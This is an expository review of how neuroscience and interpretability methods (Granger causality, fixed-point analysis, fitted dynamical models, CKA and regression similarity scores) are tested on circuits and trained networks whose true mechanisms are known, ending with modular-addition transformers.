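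Granger causality can point against the flow of information when a sender corrects a receiver's mistakes. Suppose A knows that a number is 10 and wants to tell B over a noisy line. B sends back its current estimate without noise, and A replies with the remaining error. If B's estimate is 6, A sends 4. Because of the noise, B moves only to 9, so A sends 1. An analyst who has both histories can predict A's last signal exactly, since 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. From A's history alone, the analyst couldn't know how far B had moved. B's past therefore improves the prediction of A much more than A's past improves the prediction of B, because the noise on the line makes B's next estimate uncertain even with both histories. As a result, Granger causality gives the stronger arrow from B to A, although the number travels from A to B.

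The arrow correctly shows that B's estimates affect what A sends, but it doesn't show the path of the message. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that measures of this kind don't identify what information an influence carries. They instead define a flow of information about a particular message, such as which picture an animal is looking at, and prove that this flow always includes an unbroken path from input to output.

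### A crab circuit with known wiring

Biologists know the wiring of a few small circuits in real animals. One is in the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*, where three groups of neurons, called PD, LP and PY, fire repeatedly in that order. Of the six possible one-way connections between the groups, five exist, all of them inhibitory, and the one from PY to PD is missing.

An earlier study by Tilman Kispersky and colleagues had applied a linear version of Granger causality to recordings from this circuit. It found three strong links, from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. These links just follow the order in which the neurons fire, and the circuit has no connection from PY to PD.

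To reconstruct the circuit in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) had to both replace the linear model with a GLM of the spikes and judge each connection by the size of its effect instead of its statistical significance.

| Model | Judged by significance | Judged by size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model of firing rates | Wrong | Wrong |
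| GLM of spikes | Wrong | Matches the known wiring |

Significance tests on the GLM could not identify the missing connection because all six connections were highly significant. In a long recording, even a tiny effect can be significant. When Gerhard and colleagues ranked the connections by size, the missing one came last, as it did in recordings from three other crabs. Thirty seconds of data were enough for stable estimates. The rhythm also persisted when they deleted this connection from the fitted model.

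The result is impressive because these neurons communicate partly through gradual changes in voltage, which a recording of spikes doesn't capture. But the test was small, and a random guess would pick the missing connection out of six one time in six. The method may effectively have had to choose among only three. The other three connections, which run against the firing order, all came out as strongly inhibitory because the receiving neurons never fired soon after the sending ones. Inhibition would produce that silence, but a regular rhythm could too. Repeating the analysis on more crabs shows that the answer is reliable, but a bias caused by the rhythm would probably repeat as well.

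Gerhard and colleagues also needed a threshold to turn the ranking into a wiring diagram, and they suggest basing it on roughly how many connections are expected from prior knowledge. That is easy when five out of six possible connections exist, but in most brain circuits researchers would have to pick out a small number of real connections from a very large number of possible ones. For this purpose, *Reconstructing neuronal circuitry from parallel spike trains* tunes its method to make as few errors as possible on simulated circuits with known wiring, then applies it to recordings from rats. How well the tuning carries over depends on how closely the simulated circuits resemble the rats' circuits.

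### From wiring back to activity

As complete maps of small nervous systems become available, researchers can also try the reverse, predicting activity from known wiring. A map shows which neurons connect but usually leaves out other properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input.

Even a single unit can show how much this matters. Suppose a unit receives a constant input of 1 and feeds half its own activity back to itself, and its response is its total input multiplied by a gain g. Its activity settles at

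x = g(1 + 0.5x), or x = g / (1 − 0.5g)

The same wiring produces an activity of 2 with a gain of 1 and an activity of 18 with a gain of 1.8. One measurement of the activity is enough to work out the gain.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same question in whole networks. Beiran explains the setup in a recorded talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. One simulated network, the teacher, stands for a nervous system that researchers have mapped. A second network, the student, has the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, which training adjusts until the student reproduces what the teacher does. Students often learned the teacher's task while their neurons behaved differently from the teacher's, so the wiring and the task together weren't enough to determine the activity. When training also used recordings from a small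 subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's activity agreed with the teacher's. However, the two networks differed only in their parameter values, so this result doesn't show what would happen with the kind of model mismatch that produced false links in Das and Fiete's ring.

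## Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Neuroscientists often train a recurrent network on the same task as an animal, then study the network for ideas about the animal's brain. They have full access to the network's weights and activity, but they still have to work out the algorithm it learned, and the analysis they use to do this also needs checking.

### Fixed-point analysis

A widely used analysis comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. At any moment, the activity of a network's N units is a list of N numbers, called its state. With the input held constant, the weights determine how quickly each of these numbers changes:

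dx/dt = F(x)

A fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0, so the network stays there unless disturbed. If all nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable, like the attractors that held word meanings in Plaut and Shallice's network. If nearby states approach it in some directions and leave it in others, it is a saddle, like a mountain pass where a small push sends a ball into one valley or the other.

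Finding a stable fixed point can be as easy as letting the network run until it stops changing. Saddles are harder to find because the network moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak find both kinds by minimising

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer repeatedly adjusts x to make q smaller, without following the network's own motion, so it can reach a saddle as well as a stable point.

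They illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

At the point (0.5, 0.5), the two rates of change are 0.375 and −0.25, so q is about 0.10. Searches from different starting points end at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) or (0, 0), where q is zero.

The next step is to linearise the equations by replacing them near each fixed point with simpler ones that involve only sums and multiples of the variables. Near (0, 0), x₁² is tiny, so the first equation becomes dx₁/dt = x₂ and the second stays the same. Here, a small displacement in the direction (1, 0.37) grows at a rate of 0.37, and one in the direction (1, −1.37) shrinks at a rate of 1.37. After five units of time, the first is about six times as large and the second has shrunk to about a thousandth of its size. The point is therefore a saddle, and the side on which the state leaves it determines which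 of the other two points it reaches. The same calculation shows that those two points are stable.

The search can also find slow points, where the state barely moves during a trial. One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 100 units and output the average of its last two inputs, so it had to store two numbers. An ideal solution would be a flat sheet of fixed points, with one dimension for each number. Training instead produced a sheet of slow points, which was good enough for trials of about 30 seconds.

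To test this account, they replaced the network with a series of linear systems, each based on the nearest slow point. These systems stored a new input accurately but were less accurate at moving the previous one into second place. This test is close to Jonas and Kording's standard of understanding a part well enough to replace it, but it applies to the whole network's behaviour.

### A memory with eight states

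Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three binary digits. It has three inputs, each of which occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1, and three outputs. Each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network needs 2³ = 8 memories.

They started 600 searches from states that the network had passed through while switching between memories, and found 26 fixed points.

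| Type of fixed point | Number | Directions in which nearby states move away | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8 | 0 | Each holds one memory |
| Saddle | 16 | 1 | They lie between memories |
| Other | 2 | 4 | No obvious use |

In a plot of the three main patterns of activity, the eight stable points sit roughly at the corners of a cube. Neighbouring corners differ by one digit, so a pulse that changes one digit moves the state along an edge. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks that people design to store eight patterns. The extra saddles show that a learned solution can include features that no designer would have added.

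Finding a saddle doesn't show that the network uses it. Sussillo and Barak tested whether it did in the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by gradually increasing the pulse from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until one was strong enough to send the state to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle marks the point of no return for that switch, which is only one of 24 possible switches of a single digit.

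Fixed points can explain a network's behaviour even if its state never goes near them. Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the state moved in a loop around a fixed point, and the linearised equations at that point closely predicted the frequency. Sussillo and Barak kept all these tasks simple and said it remained to be seen whether the method would work on harder ones.

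### Choosing between motion and colour

In 2013, Valerio Mante and colleagues used this approach to explain how the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, might handle a more demanding decision. Monkeys watched moving, coloured dots and had to judge either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. The researchers trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task and compared its activity with recordings from the monkeys.

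Both signals reached the network whatever the cue was, and the recurrent connections determined which one had a lasting effect. The network therefore didn't need to block the irrelevant signal at the input, whereas one might expect the brain to block it before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. For each cue, the network had a line of approximately fixed points, called a line attractor, and the position of the network's state along this line recorded the evidence so far. A new piece of evidence pushed the state off the line, and a set of weights called the selection vector determined how far along the line the state had moved when it returned.

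Changing the selection vector can change the decision. In an invented example, a piece of motion evidence pushes two units by 1 and 0.5, and a piece of colour evidence pushes them by 0.5 and 1.

| Task | Selection vector | Lasting effect of motion | Lasting effect of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | (1, −0.5) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Judge colour | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 |

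The network shows that this mechanism can perform the task, but not that monkeys use it. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted models directly to the monkeys' recordings and found two mechanisms that explained the responses equally well. The cue changed the recurrent dynamics in the first, much as in the network, and slightly changed the inputs in the second. The second mechanism implies particular effects of attention in the sensory areas that supply those inputs, so recordings from those areas could help decide between the two.

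### Thousands of networks, one task

If networks can learn different solutions to the same task, a match between one network and a brain might be a coincidence. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examined how much solutions vary. The researchers combined four architectures, two rules for turning a unit's total input into activity, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations 30 times from different random starting weights, giving 2,880 networks for each task. The tasks were the three-digit memory, producing sine waves, and a version of Mante's task in which the network had to add up one of two noisy signals.

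The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' activity, which is the shape their states trace out during the task. They used standard scores of how well a linear transformation can align two networks' activity. On these scores, the networks fell into groups by architecture and by activity rule, even though all performed the task well. In one comparison, trained networks were more like untrained networks with the same activity rule than like trained networks with the other rule.

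They then compared the arrangement of fixed points. For the memory task, they started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting maps of the routes between fixed points were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, as in Sussillo and Barak's network.

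In the task based on Mante's, networks of every type used approximate line attractors. The simplest architecture accumulated evidence much as Mante's network did, while the more complex ones spread the accumulation over many patterns of activity instead of one. The arrangement of fixed points again differed according to the activity rule.

The method may make the networks look somewhat more alike than they are. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so for the memory task they left out those with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total. Some of the similarity is also unsurprising, because any network that holds eight memories through long gaps needs eight states that barely change. The similar routes between those states are stronger evidence of a shared solution.

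These results affect what researchers can conclude when a network resembles a brain. A high geometric score may reflect the choice of activity rule, and a network that hasn't learned the task could score higher than one that has. A matching arrangement of fixed points is better evidence that the network and the brain work similarly. But if nearly every successful network has that arrangement, the match gives little reason to think the brain resembles one architecture more than another.

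Networks that share an arrangement may still differ in how their units divide the work, which varied among He and colleagues' odd-or-even networks. The number of solutions to a task therefore depends partly on how much detail researchers count as part of the solution.

### Mistaking a chain for an attractor

Researchers also train recurrent networks to reproduce brain recordings, then analyse the trained network in place of the brain. They can test this practice using recordings from a simulated network whose mechanism they know. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) did this with two networks that add up a signal over time.

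The first was a line attractor, which remembers by feeding activity back to itself. In the simplest case, a single unit with a self-connection of weight w follows

τ dz/dt = −z + wz + u

where u is its input and τ is how long its activity would last without feedback. With feedback, activity lasts for about τ/(1 − w). If τ is 10 milliseconds, a weight of 0.99 stretches this to a full second, but a weight of 0.98 gives only half a second, so the weight has to be very precise.

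The second was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its activity to the next. No stage sustains its own activity, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel through the chain. Both designs can do the task, so they are also an example of two solutions to one problem.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a standard model with five internal variables to each recording. The models reproduced both recordings very well, and both indicated a line attractor. An earlier study had proposed a score for detecting line attractors, the ratio of how long the slowest pattern of activity lasts to how long the next slowest lasts, and counted any ratio above two as a line attractor. The ratio was above 64 in both fitted models, even though one of the original networks was a chain.

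The extreme case of recording only the last neuron in a chain shows how this happens. Suppose every neuron has a τ of 10 milliseconds and receives independent noise. The last neuron's activity changes slowly because it contains noise that has travelled from all the earlier neurons. A one-neuron model can produce such slow activity only if that neuron connects to itself. Qian and colleagues' formula for unlimited data gives the following results.

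| Neurons in the chain | True self-connection | Fitted self-connection | How long activity seems to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 ms |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 35 ms |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 113 ms |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 357 ms |

Qian and colleagues proved that something similar happens when researchers record any fixed number of neurons at the end of a chain. As the chain gets longer, the fitted model becomes more like a line attractor. They found related errors in nonlinear networks, where four fitting methods produced models with the wrong long-term behaviour, including endlessly repeating rhythms. Adding units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem.

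The fitted models recovered real line attractors, even from 5% of the neurons, so this kind of analysis should find one if a brain circuit is a simple line attractor. Finding one is weaker evidence, because a chain can produce the same result. Neuroscientists have used such models to propose line attractors in real brains, including one in the hypothalamus that tracks how aggressive a mouse is. Qian and colleagues show that a good fit isn't enough to confirm these proposals, but they don't show that the proposals are wrong.

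Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the neurons directly to distinguish a chain from a line attractor. In a chain, a brief push to an early stage has a long-lasting effect, while the effect of a push to the last stage fades within about 10 milliseconds. In a line attractor, the effect depends on how far the push moves the state along the line. They leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the push.

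### Good predictions from the wrong dynamics

Until recently, developers often tested such models on simulated data from chaotic equations. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022), for example, generated spikes for 10 or 100 neurons from chaotic systems with 3 or 10 variables. The true dynamics of these systems are known, but the systems don't perform a task, and most receive little or no outside input. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), Versteeg, McCart and colleagues proposed using task-trained networks instead. The journal version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), includes five sets of simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks that include the three-digit memory and moving a simulated arm with six muscles.

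In this test, researchers train a network on a task, generate artificial spikes from its units, and fit a second model to the spikes. They can then compare the second model's activity, inputs and fixed points with those of the original network.

Versteeg and colleagues found that a model can predict activity well and still have the wrong dynamics. One reason is that large models can contain patterns that the original network didn't have, and these can go unnoticed if they don't affect the predicted firing rates. In the three-digit memory task, the researchers fitted 35 models with between 2 and 64 internal variables. The smallest missed real features of the activity, while larger ones increasingly contained these extra patterns.

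In another task, the network stored a signal in the timing of its activity relative to a rhythm, but the fitted models suggested that it used different firing rates. As the models got larger, they explained more of the variation in firing rates (from 68% to 77%), but the network's true states explained less of the variation in the models' internal states (from 97% to 92%). The model with the best predictions was therefore one of the more misleading ones.

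The other problem is that researchers rarely know a circuit's inputs, so the model has to infer them too. Suppose a unit's activity jumps from −1 to 1 and stays there. The unit could have two stable states, with a brief pulse that moves it from one to the other. Or it could have no memory at all and follow

dx/dt = −x + u

with an input u that switches to 1 and stays there. In fact, setting u = x + dx/dt makes this equation reproduce any smooth recording exactly. The recording alone can't show whether the memory is in the circuit or in its inputs.

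Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS, a widely used model, to the three-digit memory network. LFADS has one part that generates dynamics and another that infers inputs. Two versions produced almost identical activity that closely matched the true network's. The version with accurate inputs had the expected arrangement of fixed points, while the other had none at the corners of the cube because its inferred inputs were maintaining the memories.

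Strengthening the penalty on unlikely inputs helped until the model began to predict activity poorly. But the penalty favoured occasional large inputs, which suited a task with brief pulses. Versteeg and colleagues warn that the same settings probably won't work on other data.

Versteeg and colleagues tested two checks that researchers can use on real brains, where the true firing rates are unknown. The first measures prediction by hiding some neurons from the model and testing how well it predicts their activity. The second detects invented features by testing whether the model's internal state can be recovered from the firing rates it predicts. In the three-digit memory task, both checks agreed closely with measures based on the true answer. But models could pass both and still have very inaccurate inputs, and the researchers had no equivalent check for inputs.

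### Lindsay's case for testing without an answer

All these tests require researchers to know something about the original network that the method must recover. Lindsay's proposal to judge methods by whether their predictions succeed doesn't require this knowledge. The networks also don't have to work like brains, since neuroscientists would expect a useful method to reveal something about two species doing the same task, even if they did it differently. In Lindsay's view, a network only has to meet the method's assumptions. Methods for studying brain rhythms or random variation between trials therefore can't be tested on most artificial networks, which lack these features.

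When an analysis of a brain leaves something unexplained, the cause may be an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's alertness. Researchers can rule out such causes in a network by recording every unit and controlling every input.

Lindsay proposes four grades for a method's result on a given network:

1. The result is null or impossible to interpret.
2. It offers some intuition but doesn't suggest an experiment.
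3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms it.

Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, including the failures. Some methods have already done badly in less formal tests. Several studies of artificial networks found that units strongly tuned to one kind of stimulus mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

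Lindsay argues that a method passes a harder test by revealing a mechanism nobody expected than by recovering a known one. Researchers then have no known answer to check the result against, but they can test the mechanism by experiment. Sussillo and Barak did this with pulses of different strengths, which confirmed the role of the saddle, a feature nobody had designed.

The two LFADS models would both predict ordinary activity correctly, so telling them apart requires a test on which their predictions would differ. One such test is to cut off all inputs to the original network while it is holding a memory. The memory should survive if the network's own dynamics maintain it, and fade if it depends on the inputs. This is easy to do in an artificial network, but in a brain it would mean finding and silencing every input to the circuit.

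## Comparing representations when the true system is known

To test whether an artificial network works like a brain, neuroscientists often show the network and an animal the same images and score how closely the network's activity matches recordings from the animal's brain, without analysing the network's dynamics. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, ranks vision networks this way. A high score is supposed to be evidence that a network is a good model of the brain, and researchers have tested this by scoring networks against other networks whose workings they know.

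### Two kinds of score

One kind of score uses linear regression to predict each recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities. The researcher fits the weights on some images and tests them on others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

The other kind compares patterns of similarity. For each system, the researcher makes a table of how similar its responses are to every pair of images, then measures how well the two tables agree. Nobody has to match units to neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works this way, as does a close relative called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The simplest version of CKA subtracts each unit's average activity, then measures the similarity of two images by multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding up the products. If K and L are the two systems' tables,

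CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. In this made-up example, network A has one unit that separates animals from cars, network B has one that separates cats from dogs, and network C has both.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Dog | 1 | −1 | 1 and −1 |
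| Car | −2 | 0 | −2 and 0 |

The similarity of the cat and the dog is 1 × 1 = 1 in network A, −1 in network B, and 1 − 1 = 0 in network C. Over all pairs, CKA is 0.95 between A and C but 0.32 between B and C. Network C makes both distinctions, but its CKA with A is much higher because its first unit varies more than its second.

With regression, however, C predicts both A and B perfectly, because the weight on the unneeded unit can be set to zero. But A can't predict C's second unit, and B can't predict its first.

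### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Han and colleagues first compared trained networks with recordings from the visual areas of macaque monkeys. In three of the four areas, networks with very different architectures got almost the same regression scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks designed to mimic it scored higher. Either the architectures were about equally good models of the other three areas, or the scores didn't reflect their differences.

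To find out, they replaced the brain with an artificial network and tested whether the scores could identify its architecture from six candidates:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters all over an image
- CORnet-S, which is recurrent
- ViT-B/32, a transformer, which uses attention layers to combine information from different parts of the image
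- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between mixing information within patches of the image and mixing it between them

The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but had started training from different random weights, except for the Mixer, where it was an exact copy. The test was easier than a real experiment because the recordings had no noise, covered 3,000 units in a layer, and came from an architecture that was among the candidates.

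Regression identified the right architecture for most layers but a wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases where the target was ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections, which it doesn't. This mistake is serious because an earlier study argued for recurrent connections in the primate visual system partly on the grounds that recurrent networks predicted neural activity better. CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for every target, although some wrong ones came close. The gap widened when the researchers recorded every unit.

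The choice of images also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how well a score singled out the right architecture with

identifiability = (score of the right architecture − average score of the others) / (sum of the two)

This measure is the difference between the right architecture's score and the average score of the others, divided by their sum. If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, it is 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.14. It was higher for photographs and computer-generated pictures of objects than for images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses for the first two visual areas. But the texture set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000 each, so its size may explain part of the gap between image sets.

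In a real experiment, no candidate will match the brain in every detail, so researchers usually hope to identify a general feature of its design. Han and colleagues tested whether comparing networks can do this. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving out the targets' own architectures. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and in 7 layers of ResNet34, a convolutional network, their CKA scores did not differ significantly. Even a perfect candidate might not stand out in a real experiment, because AlexNet predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet.

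### When the best fit is the wrong model

Han and colleagues' recordings had no noise, unlike real data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested networks against noisy human behaviour. The data came from a large earlier experiment in which people looked at three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. A vision network can do this task by finding the two pictures with the most similar activity and choosing the third. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million of these choices by reweighting and mixing each network's units. Several networks predicted people's choices almost as well as the disagreement between people allows, and no single network was significantly better than the others.

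They then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with one network repeatedly predicting other networks' choices better than the networks that had generated them.

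Allowing less reweighting made it easier to identify the right network, but the networks then predicted people's real choices less well. A researcher who tries to get the best predictions may therefore lose the ability to tell the networks apart. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, similarly found that reweighting in simulated brain scans improved the fit of both the true model and a rival, without consistently making it easier to choose between them. In their simpler simulations, whether regression or RSA was better at picking the true model depended on how the response arose from the stimuli and on which version of RSA they used.

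Avitan and Golan tested only one behavioural task, and they caution that the problem could be more or less severe with recordings from neurons. Their test was easy in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates.

### Strong signals and weak ones

Network C looked like network A because one of its two features produced more activity than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that trained networks also have this imbalance. In their simplest experiment, a network received 32 binary digits and had to report two features of them. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

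*Representation biases* examined the last layer before the output, where the easy and hard features play the same role, each determining one answer. It found that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in this layer's activity and the hard one for about 5%.

The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest arose because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two digits is on by checking for "either, but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods need different intermediate signals, so the activity devoted to a hard feature can be spread over many patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first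 and counted every pattern of its four digits, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less of the activity than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

Principal component analysis ranks patterns by variance, so it finds the easy feature first. When the researchers kept only the top two components of one network's activity, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Someone who plotted the top two would see two distinct clusters and might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

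Similarity scores have the same problem. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one and nothing else varies, the formula for CKA gives a network with both features a score of 0.995 against an easy-only network and 0.10 against a hard-only one. In some comparisons, two networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to a network that had learned easy ones.

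A regression score can mislead in the same way, because a model that captures only the easy feature will explain much of the explainable activity. Lampinen and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that this could also apply to brains. If brains represent simple features more strongly, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording while missing the most complex and interesting computations.

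The weak signal in these networks still mattered. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a network's answers about one feature, without changing its answers about the other, by pushing its activity in the direction associated with that feature. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller push.

Simple features don't always produce the strongest signal. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the activity than its colour did, although colour was easier to learn. One combination of training methods also produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. So researchers can't correct for the bias just by assuming that the strongest signal comes from the simplest feature.

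### One function, many patterns of activity

A network's activity can also change without changing what the network computes. Suppose we multiply the activity of network C's second unit by 10 and divide the unit's outgoing weights by 10. The output stays the same, but C's score against network A falls from 0.95 to 0.03, and its score against network B rises from 0.32 to almost 1.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in linear networks with two layers of weights. They proved that the middle layer can have almost any pattern of activity while the network still solves its task. To illustrate this, they chose weights that made a plot of the middle layer's activity look like an elephant.

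A much smaller change can also affect the scores. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced evenly around a circle. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, the responses to north and east have a similarity of 0. Turning all four preferences by 45 degrees raises this to 0.5 (the similarity of a direction with itself is 1). The neurons still carry complete information about the direction, so any task that treats all directions alike can be done equally well before and after the turn.

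*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting them, as an extreme case of the argument. A simple scheme works for addition. To add 5 and 3, the owner of the data adds a secret number to each, say 71 and 48, and sends a computer the results, 76 and 51. The computer adds these and keeps the last two digits of 127, which are 27. The owner then subtracts the last two digits of 71 + 48, which are 19, and gets 8. If the owner picks new secret numbers at random each time, the numbers inside the computer show no pattern related to 5, 3 or 8, although the computer is adding correctly. Fully homomorphic encryption can do this for any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

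A system can therefore compute with information that no simple analysis of its activity would reveal. This shows only what is possible, and nobody is suggesting that brains encrypt their signals. *Representation biases* notes that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why brains and trained networks use simpler formats. Braun and colleagues found that if a network has to keep working when its weights change slightly at random, its similarity table has to reflect the task. Having to tolerate noisy input or generalise to new examples doesn't have this effect. If brains have to tolerate random changes in their connections, researchers may learn more about them from similarity scores than the elephant example suggests.

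### What the scores can support

Defenders of these scores can accept most of these results, because a score can be useful for ranking models without identifying a mechanism. For a device that decodes brain signals, an accurate prediction is useful whatever produces it. A high similarity score can also reflect a shared computation, as it did when the networks that computed both features looked like the easy-only networks.

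Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, similarly conclude that CKA scores are informative about what can be read out from a group of units, but not about how the group is organised. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some of them in a way that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. The specialised networks had an average CKA score of 0.976 against an ordinary network, the same as other ordinary networks had, and all the networks were about 98.5% accurate. But the specialised networks were organised differently inside, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28%, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones.

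In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers don't have to choose between predicting well and identifying the right mechanism. They propose comparing a model with a brain in the same way as one animal's brain with another's. Researchers would find the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's activity accurately from another's, then use it to predict the brain from the model and the model from the brain. Predicting the model from the brain can expose features of the model that the brain lacks. In the earlier example, network C predicts B perfectly, but B fails to predict C, which shows that C contains something extra.

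Researchers tested the idea on copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Plain linear regression between copies was only moderately accurate, because each unit's nonlinear activation function distorted the relationship. A mapping that inverted the activation function, applied a linear regression and then reapplied the function predicted activity better and told the network's layers apart better. This is good evidence that accurate prediction and telling representations apart don't have to conflict. However, all the copies had the same architecture, so the test didn't show that the method could have avoided mistaking ResNet18 for a recurrent network. Mapping in both directions also separated models of the human visual system more clearly, but nobody knows which of those models is right.

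Better stimuli are a more direct remedy. Han and colleagues suggest designing images that rival architectures should respond to differently. For example, distant parts of an image shouldn't affect each other's processing in a network with only local connections, but they could in a densely connected network. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this approach in simulations, where images chosen to make the models disagree identified the true model more often than random images did.

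Interventions can test a proposed match between two networks more directly than any similarity score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted a linear map from one model's activity to another's, then scrambled the map with a random rotation. The map's predictions became worse than guessing the average, but the similarity score CKA didn't change because it doesn't use the map. The paper instead recommends disturbing the first model, using the map to work out the equivalent disturbance in the second, and checking whether the two outputs change in the same way.

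*Representation biases* argues that interventions, too, can miss parts of how a system works. Researchers usually choose what to disturb using regression, principal components or clustering, so they may never test a feature that these methods miss. A strong disturbance can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make one of several look like the only one. The paper recommends checking whether the features found so far account for everything the system does. In the network with two features, the easy one explains only one of the two answers, so a researcher would know to keep looking. A brain does so many things that researchers may not be able to list them all for this check.

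## Small trained networks explained in more than one way

When a small network performs one exactly defined task, researchers can observe all of its behaviour by running every possible input. In the smallest networks, they can even test every explanation of a given kind. They know in advance what function the network computes, but not the mechanism it uses. They can therefore use these networks to check whether researchers who study the same behaviour reach the same explanation, and whether their usual tests are strict enough to reject a wrong one.

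### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the identities

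cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer then scores 5, while an answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

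Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by examining the network's weights and activity and by removing particular frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a very different network, one that generates images.

### The clock and the pizza

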